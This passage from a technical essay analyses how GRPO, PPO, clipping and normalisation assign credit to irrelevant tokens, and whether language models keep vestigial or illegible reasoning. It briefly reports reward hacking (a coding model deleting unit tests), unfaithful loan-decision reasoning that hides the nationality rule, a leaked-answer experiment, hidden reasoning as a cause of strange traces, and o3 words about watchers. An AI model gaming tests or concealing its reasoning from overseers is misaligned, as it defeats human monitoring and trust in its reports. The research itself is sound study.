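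Negative overlap does damage when two tasks need opposite changes. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, study this in training that rewards a model if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, this objective multiplies the usual gradient by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With four attempts, the weight is about 2.9 for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time. If the gradients of the hard prompts conflict with those of the other prompts, an update can raise the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds while lowering the chance that a single attempt does.

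If spillover strengthens a harmful action, the action's own score term counteracts the spillover. In the runs with the highest counterexample reward, the share of correct programs that Bottman and Oblomkov's models called correct recovered from lows of 13% and 30% to 45% and 52% by step 100. A likely reason is that answering "buggy" on correct programs still received no reward, while the spillover from buggy programs weakened.

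The two-parameter policy would behave similarly if "Well" lowered the chance of a right answer by five percentage points. At first, each update would lower the logit of "Well" by 0.0125 through its own term but raise it by 0.045 through the check, so "Well" would become more likely. Once checking became routine, the contribution from the check would shrink and "Well" would start to lose probability. But if "Well" has no effect on the answer, its own term is always zero, and the expected update never reverses what it gained from the check.

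## Do practical algorithms keep the expected credit at zero?

Spillover happens even when the expected update is the exact gradient of expected reward. In PPO and GRPO, the expected update can also differ from that gradient. Both algorithms adjust the number that multiplies each score. An irrelevant action's expected credit is guaranteed to stay at zero only if that number doesn't depend on the action.

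### Weights that depend only on rewards

With rewards of 1 or 0, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves an irrelevant opener's expected credit at zero, because the opener doesn't affect any of the rewards. The subtraction makes the credit for useful actions slightly too small, because the mean includes each response's own reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the resulting advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by a constant, which is 15/16 for a group of 16.

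Dividing by the group's standard deviation also preserves the zero, but it changes how much each question counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that with large groups and no clipping, GRPO in effect maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the chance of a right answer, $p$. The slope of this function is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is 2 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 10 for one it gets right 99% of the time. Very easy and very hard questions therefore get extra weight.

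The division also makes the random pushes shrink less on easy questions. As the share of right answers rises from 50% to 99%, the mean squared advantage in a group of 16 falls by a factor of 25 without the division but only about 7 with it. The probabilities of irrelevant choices on easy questions therefore drift faster than they would without the division, though still with no preferred direction.

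Some versions of GRPO discard groups whose responses are all right or all wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the advantage estimates for the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias. But whether a group is discarded depends only on its rewards, so an irrelevant action still gets zero expected credit.

When rewards can take more than two values, dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can make the expected credit nonzero. Suppose a response that opens with "Well" always earns 0.1, while one that opens with "So" earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Both openers have an expected return of 0.1. In a group with one response of each kind, the division gives the better response an advantage of $+1$ and the worse one $-1$. "Well" does better 90% of the time, so its average advantage is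 $+0.8$. Without the division, its advantage would be $+0.05$ 90% of the time and $-0.45$ the other 10%, which averages to zero. The division therefore makes training favor the safer opener in this example.

### Samples from an out-of-date policy

The proof that the score averages to zero assumes that the current policy chose the actions. In practice, the policy often changes between generating an episode and learning from it.

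Suppose the model wrote "Well" 50% of the time when it generated a batch, and earlier updates have since raised that to 62%. The average score under the old probabilities is

$$0.5 \times 0.38 - 0.5 \times 0.62 = -0.12$$

With no baseline and right answers 90% of the time, the expected change in the logit of "Well" is $0.9 \times (-0.12)$, or about $-0.11$. This update moves the policy back toward the one that generated the batch. A baseline of 0.9 would remove this effect, because the average advantage would be zero after either opener.

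PPO and GRPO correct for the difference with the ratio $\rho_t$. In this example, the ratio multiplies the score by 1.24 for "Well" and by 0.76 for "So", and the average is zero again:

$$0.5 \times 1.24 \times 0.38 - 0.5 \times 0.76 \times 0.62 = 0$$

This correction is exact only if the episodes in the update have not already influenced the policy. When the algorithm takes several steps on the same episodes, the second step starts from a policy that those episodes have already changed. Oertell and colleagues note that PPO may then no longer follow the true policy gradient.

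For example, suppose the model writes "Well" 90% of the time and "So" otherwise, and a coin toss decides whether the advantage is $+1$ or $-1$. If an episode opens with "So" and the step size is 1, the ratio for "So" after one step is 2.15 if the advantage was positive and 0.43 if it was negative. The ratio multiplies the next update, so a second step strengthens "So" much more after a good result than it weakens it after a bad one. Averaged over all possible episodes, two unclipped steps lower the logit of "Well" by 0.07, so reusing episodes without clipping favors the rarer option.

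### How clipping favors common tokens

Clipping has the opposite effect because its limits are proportional to a token's old probability. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for language models, works out the upper limits for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token with an old probability of 0.01 has a limit of 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Upper clipping therefore never affects tokens that start above about 0.83. In that system's training runs, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

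*BandPO* (2026) also points out that the largest increase the rule allows in a token's probability shrinks to zero as that probability does, while the limit has no effect on very probable tokens.

These limits matter even if no response is used twice. Developers often generate a large batch of responses, split it into smaller batches and update the model after each one. The earlier updates change the policy, so some tokens in later batches are already outside the permitted range before their own episodes have been used in an update.

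Suppose the model wrote "So" 10% of the time when it generated the batch, and random pushes from the first few updates have since raised its logit by 0.3. Its probability is now 13%, above the limit of 12%. From here on, an episode that opens with "So" has no effect if its advantage is positive, but still lowers the probability of "So" if its advantage is negative. With advantages of $+1$ and $-1$ equally likely, the expected change in the logit of "So" is

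$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.13 \times 0.87 \approx -0.057$$

If the random pushes had instead lowered the logit by 0.3, the probability of "So" would be 7.6%, below its lower limit of 8%. Then only the upward pushes would count, and the expected change would be about $+0.035$. The two cases are equally likely, so on average the logit of "So" falls by about 0.011 per update. "Well" stays within its own limits in both cases.

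The same asymmetry appears with a smaller push. Changing the logit by $+0.21$ takes "So" past its upper limit, but changing it by $-0.21$ doesn't take it to the lower one. If both openers started at 50%, a push of $\pm 0.3$ wouldn't take either past a limit, and there would be no bias.

So clipping can give drift a preferred direction, toward whichever opener was already more common.

### Clipping and entropy

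*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that upper clipping makes the policy more predictable, lowering its entropy, while lower clipping makes it less predictable. The proof covers small steps for a softmax with a separate logit for each token.

The result assumes that the policy gives one token nearly all the probability, which is common in language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training on grade-school math problems, and at 92% of positions after 360 steps.

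When one token has most of the probability, mostly rare tokens reach the clipping limits. If the top token falls from 99% to 98%, the combined probability of the others doubles from 1% to 2%, far beyond a limit of 20%. Upper clipping then stops the rare tokens from gaining more, and lower clipping stops them from losing more when the top token rises. Park and colleagues trained a model with randomly initialized weights, whose token probabilities were nearly equal, on random rewards. Clipping didn't bias its entropy, which stayed roughly constant.

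They also tested the effect under realistic conditions, using a Qwen2.5-3B model, correct rewards and the widely used AdamW optimizer. After one ordinary update, they made four copies of the model and varied only the clipping rule for the next update. Upper clipping lowered the average entropy per token by about 0.0015, and lower clipping raised it by about 0.0006. Clipping therefore caused the difference, although the test covered only a single update.

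In longer runs of Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with random rewards and both clipping limits at 0.2, upper clipping had the larger effect and entropy fell. With correct rewards, entropy fell even without upper clipping, because training also suppresses wrong solutions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, similarly found that raising the upper limit delayed the loss of entropy but didn't prevent it.

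### Training on random rewards

Random rewards provide the cleanest test of these biases because no token affects the reward. If training still consistently favors certain tokens, that preference must come from the algorithm.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A co-author had earlier reported a gain of 15.8 points from random rewards in the Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

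Training on random rewards raised the share of solutions in which the model wrote Python code from 65% to more than 90%, although the model couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. The reward couldn't have favored code, because it was independent of everything the model wrote.

The habit happens to help this model. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

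Training with random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. This fits the idea that training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, which improves accuracy only if that behavior produces correct answers more often than the alternatives. One version of OLMo 2 already used code in 98% of its solutions, but it was right only 21% of the time with code, compared with 40% without.

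Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways to test whether it was responsible. In one condition they removed it from the objective, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that the model took only one step per batch, which keeps every ratio at 1. Neither code use nor accuracy rose reliably over 650 steps in any of these conditions. But results without clipping varied greatly between random seeds, and some runs improved by chance, so the comparison supports the clipping explanation but does not prove it.

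Oertell and colleagues used the same Qwen model in their tests with random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, which approximates the natural policy gradient. It could change considerably in either direction under PPO and GRPO. Of two GRPO runs that differed only in random seed, one improved and the other got worse.

Oertell and colleagues also tested a bandit with two equally good actions, which removes language and reasoning from the problem. REINFORCE showed no preference, but GRPO favored whichever action was more likely at the start. This is the clearest evidence that GRPO can strengthen an action only because it was already common. The researchers attribute the behavior to heuristics such as clipping and normalization. But with random rewards, normalizing by the standard deviation can't create a preference by itself, so the likely causes are clipping and the use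 of out-of-date samples.

### Does clipping explain the accuracy gains?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping explains the higher scores. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with settings based on those of Shao and colleagues. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping also never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

One paper calculated that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. But this comparison measures size and ignores direction. With random rewards, the unclipped part pushes in random directions, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. If the correction were 17 times smaller but always pointed the same way, its total would be as large after about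 300 updates. The correction may partly cancel out too, so the comparison leaves open whether clipping matters.

Like Park and colleagues, they found that entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. They also derive that, in a choice between two options, entropy without clipping rises to leading order if the more likely option has a probability above about 82%, and falls if that probability is lower.

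Chen and colleagues suggest that random rewards help strong models because such models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They define the damage from random rewards as the credit that right answers lose compared with accurate rewards. For a group of $G$ responses with $n$ right answers, the expected damage is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 with 12 right answers, the right answers lose a total credit of 3 on average. Accurate rewards would have given them a total credit of exactly 3, so their expected remaining credit is zero. The same is true for every value of $n$. A strong model makes training less noisy, because the lost credit varies less when nearly all the answers are right. This can explain smoother training curves, but not why accuracy would rise on average.

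Another explanation is that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, both rates were 0%.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the training data. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. They also found that the chat format used in testing had lowered the untrained model's score on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to the score it could already reach without that format.

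Chen and colleagues object to contamination as an explanation for the gains from random rewards. They report that a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs also improved with random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less, even though its training data may also have included the test. The Llama result is weak evidence against contamination, because they also report signs that both the base model and the stronger model had been trained on MATH-500.

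The best evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained OLMo 2 on synthetic arithmetic problems, starting from versions of the model saved at different points in its original training. One version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. But the effect was erratic across the 12 versions from that stage of training. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

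Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later version improved by 13.7 points on average and the earlier one by 2.9. The quality of the responses can't explain this difference, so something about the starting model must matter.

Unbiased noise could produce some of these gains, because it pulls average probabilities toward 50%. If a model rarely uses a method that works, some runs would learn to use it often, and average accuracy would rise. But in the one-logit model, noise would lower the average use of a habit that starts at 65%, as Qwen's code reasoning did, so a consistent rise above 90% would need another cause, such as the clipping bias.

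*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, treats the question as open, partly because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. But the dispute is about accuracy, and contamination wouldn't explain the bandit result, the entropy measurements or the controlled test with AdamW, which all indicate that clipping favors common choices. These results don't show how much of a particular habit in a language model comes from clipping.

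### When the weight depends on length

The original version of GRPO also divides each response's update by the number of tokens in the response. Every token in a response of length $L$ then has weight $A/L$, so an action that makes the response longer changes its own weight.

Suppose a model has finished its answer and can stop or add closing remarks that double the length of the response. The remarks don't affect the reward, and the model adds them half the time. As before, 90% of its answers are right and the baseline is 0.9. For simplicity, we measure length in multiples of the shorter response and leave out the division by the standard deviation.

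| Answer | Weight if the model stops | Weight if it adds remarks | Expected change in the logit for adding remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.0125 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.45 | +0.1125 |

Extra remarks after a wrong answer spread the penalty over more tokens, so training favors adding them. After a right answer, they dilute the reward, so training favors stopping. Both effects occur regardless of what the remarks say.

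If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, the same logit controls both cases. Right answers are nine times as common, so the two effects cancel exactly. The bias therefore arises only if the situation is related to the outcome. For instance, a model could learn to write longer responses to hard questions, which it usually gets wrong.

Liu and colleagues identified this length bias in 2025, along with the extra weight GRPO gives to very easy and very hard questions. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes the two divisions that cause these effects. The length bias can strengthen an irrelevant action even when rewards are 1 or 0, while the difficulty weighting mostly changes which questions the model learns from.

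*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared Dr. GRPO with standard GRPO on grade-school math problems, using a model with about a billion parameters. After 80 steps, two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy, and a standard GRPO run reached 52.6%. The two Dr. GRPO runs differed from each other by about as much as they differed from the standard run, so switching methods made little difference to accuracy in this short experiment. These results don't show whether it affected unnecessary text.

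### Negative credit for tool calls

Dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch gives tokens with the same advantage the same weight, whatever the length of their response. Longer responses therefore have more total influence. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (November 2026) examines how this affects models that use tools over several turns, for example to run code.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems with a multi-turn version of GRPO. Accuracy rose at first and later fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model called tools about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

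For each batch, the researchers added up the advantages on all tool-call tokens. They proved that within a group of right and wrong attempts, this sum is negative exactly when the wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn. This can happen even if most attempts succeed. The model often tried again after a failed call, and attempts with many retries were more likely to end in a wrong answer. Each retry in a wrong attempt added more tokens with a negative advantage, even when the call worked.

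Counting every token equally, instead of every attempt, gives longer attempts more weight, and this made the imbalance worse. It turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

A negative total doesn't mean that the expected update makes tool calls less likely, however. Suppose a model's first call has failed, and it will now answer correctly 20% of the time whether or not it retries. With a baseline of 0.6, a retry has an average advantage of $-0.4$, but so does the decision not to retry. If the model retries 80% of the time, the expected change in the logit for retrying is

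$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times \big(-0.4 - (-0.4)\big) = 0$$

Retries have negative total credit because they occur in attempts that are already going badly. As with the cheerful word after an arithmetic check, this correlation gives them no expected credit of their own.

The multi-turn method does move the expected credit away from zero, though to a smaller extent. It counts each attempt's reward once per turn when it calculates the group mean, so the baseline depends partly on how many turns the model took. Clipping and repeated steps could add further bias.

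The researchers' fix raised Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.61 percentage points. It cancels negative totals on tool-call tokens, but it also rewards the choice between using a tool and answering directly, and retrains the model on calls from earlier successful attempts, so the improvement doesn't show how much harm the negative totals did.

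## Do language models keep useless reasoning after reinforcement learning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. Training often rewards only the answer, so a trace can contain many passages that don't affect the reward. Reading the trace isn't enough to identify them, because a passage that looks pointless can still affect the answer, and one that looks like careful work can have no effect.

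### The vestigial-reasoning argument

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the text in models' reasoning traces is left over from training, like a vestigial organ. Early in training, some kinds of reasoning tend to accompany right answers, so the updates make that reasoning more likely. The model then learns to reach the same answers without writing the steps down. After that, the written steps no longer affect the reward, so training does not push the model to drop them.

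The last step agrees with the zero-credit result, in which "Well" also stayed common after it stopped affecting the answer. In GRPO, a model that is right 99.5% of the time also gets few updates, because about 96% of its groups of eight contain only right answers.

According to the post, written and internal reasoning compete, and the result depends on how often the starting model wrote the right reasoning and how hard the steps are to do internally. The post applies this idea to an Anthropic experiment in which models found a leaked answer in their prompt. Training on outcomes made the models slightly more likely to admit using the leak, but the improvement soon leveled off. The post's explanation is that mentioning the leaked answer gets no further credit once a model can use it equally well without mentioning it.

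### The loan experiment

The post's main evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct played a loan officer. Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. Applicants were equally likely to be American or Canadian, and the correct decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model had to write its reasoning before its recommendation. The researchers trained it using GRPO with groups of eight responses, and gave up to 2 points for the correct recommendation, 0.5 for the required format and 0.5 for a valid answer.

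The model learned the rule within about 150 steps, but it never gave nationality as a reason for its decision. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly when summarizing the application.

Andy Arditi, one of the study's authors, then tested whether the trained model needed its reasoning by forcing it to start its response with the recommendation.

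| Condition | Share of right recommendations |
|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 99.5% |
| Without reasoning, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Without reasoning, instructions that ask only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and that accuracy fell without it because the situation was unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop. But guessing would score about 50%, and without the reasoning the model kept only 48% to 63% of its advantage over guessing. Its error rate rose from 0.5% to at least 18.7%.

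A different test in the original study suggests that the model was using its reasoning. The researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt and left the reasoning unchanged. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. When the prompt and the reasoning pointed to different decisions, the model usually followed the reasoning.

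The reasons stated in the traces are misleading, but the slant of a trace could still affect the recommendation. The model described a $1,090 gap between income and expenses as a minor concern for a Canadian applicant, but as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American. The recommendation usually follows the trace and nearly always matches the applicant's nationality, so the slant of the trace must usually match it too.

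So the trace is partly redundant but still has an effect, because the model can often do without it yet relies on it when it is present.

The experiment also can't show that useless reasoning survives on its own. The model received a format reward for putting its reasoning between tags, and a KL penalty pulled its writing toward that of the original model. Either could have preserved the reasoning after it stopped being useful.

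### Is correlation with reward enough?

The post's summary of its argument, "Reasoning is reinforced when it correlates with reward", is true of a single batch but not of the expected update. In the arithmetic example, "Great" appeared mostly in successful episodes but got zero expected credit because it had no effect on the answer.

The post supports its slogan with another result from the loan study. The researchers trained models on a range of approval rules, based on attributes such as gender, age, education or net income. Before training, they measured how strongly using the relevant attribute in the reasoning correlated with giving the right answer. Training tended to make the model use the attribute in its reasoning more often if the correlation was positive, and less often if it was negative.

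This result doesn't require credit for correlation alone, because the model reads its reasoning before it decides. Suppose the rule is to approve only applicants whose expenses exceed their income. An untrained model that mentions income will usually draw the sensible conclusion, which is wrong here. Say it mentions income half the time, and is right 30% of the time when it does and 50% when it doesn't. With a step size of 1, the expected change in the logit for mentioning income is

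$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.3 - 0.5) = -0.05$$

This is ordinary credit through context. In this example, reasoning that avoids the relevant attribute did help the model when training reinforced it. The post says that such reasoning does not help, which may be true by the end of training.

The same applies to the post's example of a coding model that could get its reward by deleting the unit tests. The model learned to announce this plan and then carry it out. Announcing the plan presumably made the deletion more likely, so training would have reinforced the announcement for that effect, even if the trained model would now delete the tests without it.

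The correlations in the loan study don't prove that mentioning income affected accuracy either. Some applications may make the model more likely to mention income and also be easier to judge. One could test this by having the model mention income in some continuations of the same application but not in others, then comparing its accuracy. Text that never affected the answer would need another explanation, such as batch noise, shared parameters or clipping.

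### How much reasoning goes unused?

The most direct test on a wide range of tasks comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut each trace off at different points, made the model answer immediately and checked whether its answer changed. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning, is

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

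Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the trace, and $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after only the first $k$ tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows the more they differ. A score near zero means that cutting the trace short hardly changes the answer.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, rewarding only the answer. A measure of the reasoning's importance fell on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. They then trained separate models to answer without reasoning, and for this comparison they added a second measure, which checks whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than those trained to answer directly. On the other tasks,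 they were 18 points more accurate.

This is good evidence that models can keep writing reasoning that doesn't help them. The comparison with direct answers matters because the importance score alone could mislead. If the first sentence of a long trace determined the answer, the score would be close to zero even though that sentence was essential.

But unused reasoning isn't always vestigial. Tasks where reasoning had low importance at the end of training tended to be ones where it had low importance at the start, so in many cases the model may never have relied on it. The vestigial explanation fits best where the importance of reasoning fell during training.

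Reinforcement learning can leave a model's reasoning unused even on tasks where useful reasoning is possible. On eight tasks where reasoning had almost no importance, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, and then used reinforcement learning. With 64 examples to imitate, importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy was clearly higher than the roughly 30% reached without examples.

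The vestigial argument also depends on the model learning to answer without its reasoning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked this in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, using models that carry out household tasks, science experiments and function calls. At several points in training, they compared the actions a model chose after reasoning with those it chose when forced to act immediately. Both improved in parallel. Later versions of the models were also less likely to change their action when the researchers replaced their reasoning with a trace that supported a different action.

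So the models learned to do more without reasoning, but actions chosen after reasoning stayed better throughout, by a roughly constant margin, so the reasoning hadn't become useless. Much of this evidence comes from imitation training, though Liu and colleagues report similar trends under reinforcement learning.

A long trace may also be only partly useful. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), removing the last quarter of the reasoning barely reduced accuracy. When only the first quarter was left, nearly half of the originally correct solutions were still correct. The model had often reached its answer well before it stopped writing, but most of the earlier reasoning still mattered.

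Some habits that look like products of reinforcement learning come from imitation. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on another model's traces use words such as "wait" far more often than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), training on traces with unnecessary steps affected how many such steps the model wrote. Researchers can't attribute a habit to reinforcement learning without knowing how common it was when that training began.

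The same paper found that 31.6% of right answers to its hardest problems came with invalid reasoning. It warns that the model may still have done useful reasoning internally. An invalid trace could also have influenced the answer, as the slanted loan traces did. Mismatches between traces and answers may also be temporary. In the small networks studied in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), right answers became common before right traces did, but the two came to match with longer training.

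### When models stop reasoning

Since the vestigial-reasoning post was published, several experiments have produced models that write almost nothing before their answers. The post had remarked that nobody seemed to expect this outcome, even on a task as simple as the loan decision.

In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) changed the format reward so that it also accepted an answer with no reasoning. They tested five model families and three training algorithms. In every run, the model stopped reasoning and gave only an answer.

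This wasn't because the reasoning was useless. Models that had to reason were more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons. On grade-school math, for example, Gemma-3 12B scored 94.6% when it had to reason and 86.4% when it could choose whether to.

The researchers describe this as a preference for the simplest behavior that earns a reward. A difference in expected reward could have the same effect. Suppose responses with reasoning are right 94% of the time but correctly formatted only 70% of the time, while direct answers are right 86% of the time and always correctly formatted. If a right answer and correct formatting are each worth 1 point, the expected reward is 1.64 with reasoning and 1.86 without it. Training would then favor direct answers, although they are less accurate. These numbers are hypothetical, but a longer format gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

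Reasoning can also disappear under a reward that was supposed to require it. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), one model stopped writing any reasoning partway through training but still received the format reward. Another model's reasoning gradually got shorter. Training models to imitate written reasoning before reinforcement learning prevented this in some runs.

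In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), reasoning traces shrank to about 10 tokens, including formatting, on tasks whose answers a program couldn't check, and never recovered. The paper suggests that longer traces were initially associated with lower rewards. If the extra text made the reference answer less likely, the reward systematically favored removing it.

A commenter on the vestigial-reasoning post similarly predicted that unhelpful tokens would mostly disappear in training that rewards only outcomes and penalizes length. With a length penalty, extra text lowers the reward instead of leaving it unchanged.

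The vestigial argument applies only when the extra text has no effect on the reward, so these results don't contradict it. But that condition may be less common than it seems, because reasoning can reduce reward by breaking the format, running out of space or leading the model to a worse answer. A format reward, however, can preserve useless reasoning.

### Illegible passages

Some reasoning traces contain text that no reader can follow. A study of 14 models, 10 of them trained to reason, tested how common this is on graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4o to grade the legibility of each trace. Four of the reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, sometimes wrote illegible passages, while the other six, all Claude models, did not. The four always returned to readable text for the final answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek trained to make R1 and R1-Zero,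 almost never wrote such passages, so reinforcement learning seemed partly responsible.

The results for R1 turned out to be unreliable. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports a rerun with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original study. The share of fully correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. The first company had probably set the model up badly, which can produce strings of unrelated words.

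The study's author accepted that bad setups had contaminated the results and that some of the claims lacked good evidence. Another commenter on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reported similar trouble reproducing the R1 results. The rerun didn't cover R1-Zero, QwQ or Qwen3. The study's author thinks the Qwen results depend less on the hosting company, but isn't confident.

The study also tested whether QwQ used its illegible text. Cutting each trace off where it became illegible and forcing an immediate answer produced 36% more wrong answers. But when QwQ answered each question 100 times, legibility had almost no correlation with success (0.06 on average).

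These two results are compatible. Cutting a trace short also removes any readable work that came later, so the first test doesn't prove that the strange words themselves helped. The second test, which compares whole traces, suggests that illegible reasoning worked about as well as legible reasoning. That could be true whether the strange words helped or the model ignored them.

### Six explanations for strange text

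One typology lists six possible causes of strange text in reasoning traces, and more than one may apply to the same model. The table adds the kind of evidence that would support each one.

| Cause | How it works | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful private language | The new wording lets the model reason better or in fewer tokens | Translating it into plain English makes the answers worse or the traces longer |
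| Accidental by-product | The text happened to appear in successful episodes | Removing it from the model's habits has no effect on accuracy |
| Fresh start | Filler moves the model away from a line of reasoning that isn't working | Removing it hurts, but replacing it with other filler doesn't |
| Deliberate concealment | The model hides its reasoning from people | It appears mainly when the model has something to hide |
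| Random drift | Nothing holds the wording in place | The wording differs between training runs and can be replaced without loss |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned patterns interfere with each other | It appears where both patterns apply, and suppressing one makes it disappear |

In the typology's example of a by-product, a model accidentally repeats a word in a successful episode, and the update reinforces the repetition along with the good reasoning. This reinforcement cancels out on average, so an accidental by-product needs another cause. If that cause is batch noise, the by-product is a case of random drift. Shared parameters or clipping would tend to produce the same by-product in every run.

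Text that looks like an efficient private language may not save any tokens. Late in its traces, DeepSeek-V3.2 drops verbs and abbreviates names, but when one researcher counted the tokens in one such passage, the shorthand took 92 and the same text with the words written out took 89. The abbreviation "Dg", for example, takes two tokens, while "Dog" takes one. The model also occasionally made a mistake typical of people typing Chinese on a phonetic keyboard. These findings suggest that the model imitates hurried human notes, a cause that the typology doesn't list separately.

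### Changes in wording during training

Some researchers have followed strange text through training, because it is hard to tell from a final answer how the text arose. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes experiments on two small models that had learned from R1's traces. The researchers trained them on math problems with GRPO and varied the *sampling temperature*, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens.

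In several runs that trained a small model at a high temperature with a bonus for unpredictable text, the model produced more and more nonsense while its accuracy rose or stayed the same. A trace might contain fragments of code or foreign words in the middle of a correct calculation. The calculation remained readable, and the model seemed to have learned to ignore the nonsense.

Drift alone probably didn't cause this nonsense. Several of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", became common in runs with different random seeds, whereas drift should usually favor different tokens in each run. The bonus also directly rewarded unpredictability. But in a longer run on about 64,000 problems, nonsense appeared without the bonus, and the trained model still wrote some of it at an ordinary sampling temperature.

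In other runs, the researchers rewarded the model for moving away from its original behavior. It often solved the problem normally and then added long strings of repeated punctuation, an easy way to earn the extra reward without spoiling the answer. The researchers also set tight length limits to try to produce a compressed but useful language, but the models either stayed readable or stopped doing useful calculations.

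One commenter on the experiments expects that a model that keeps writing nonsense will eventually make some use of it. If later tokens came to depend on the nonsense, it would start to receive credit through its effect on them and, though it began by accident, could become part of how the model reasons.

Another commenter had trained a model to forecast events and found that its traces became shorter, apparently because reasoning didn't help. When a penalty forced the model to write about 1,000 tokens, the traces became odd and barely coherent, and higher length targets produced complete gibberish. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it fits the idea that a length requirement can fill a trace with useless text.

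An OpenAI analysis published in March 2026 examined a much larger model, o3, during the reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common and increasingly referred to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model. They had a fairly consistent meaning, so they weren't simply noise. The analysis doesn't show whether they helped o3 reason better than ordinary words would have.

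One of the researchers involved has attributed the looping repetition for which o3 became known, such as "disclaim disclaim", almost entirely to the later safety training. If that is right, the strangest parts of o3's traces provide little evidence about how rewarding outcomes affects a model's language.

### Predicting a model's motives

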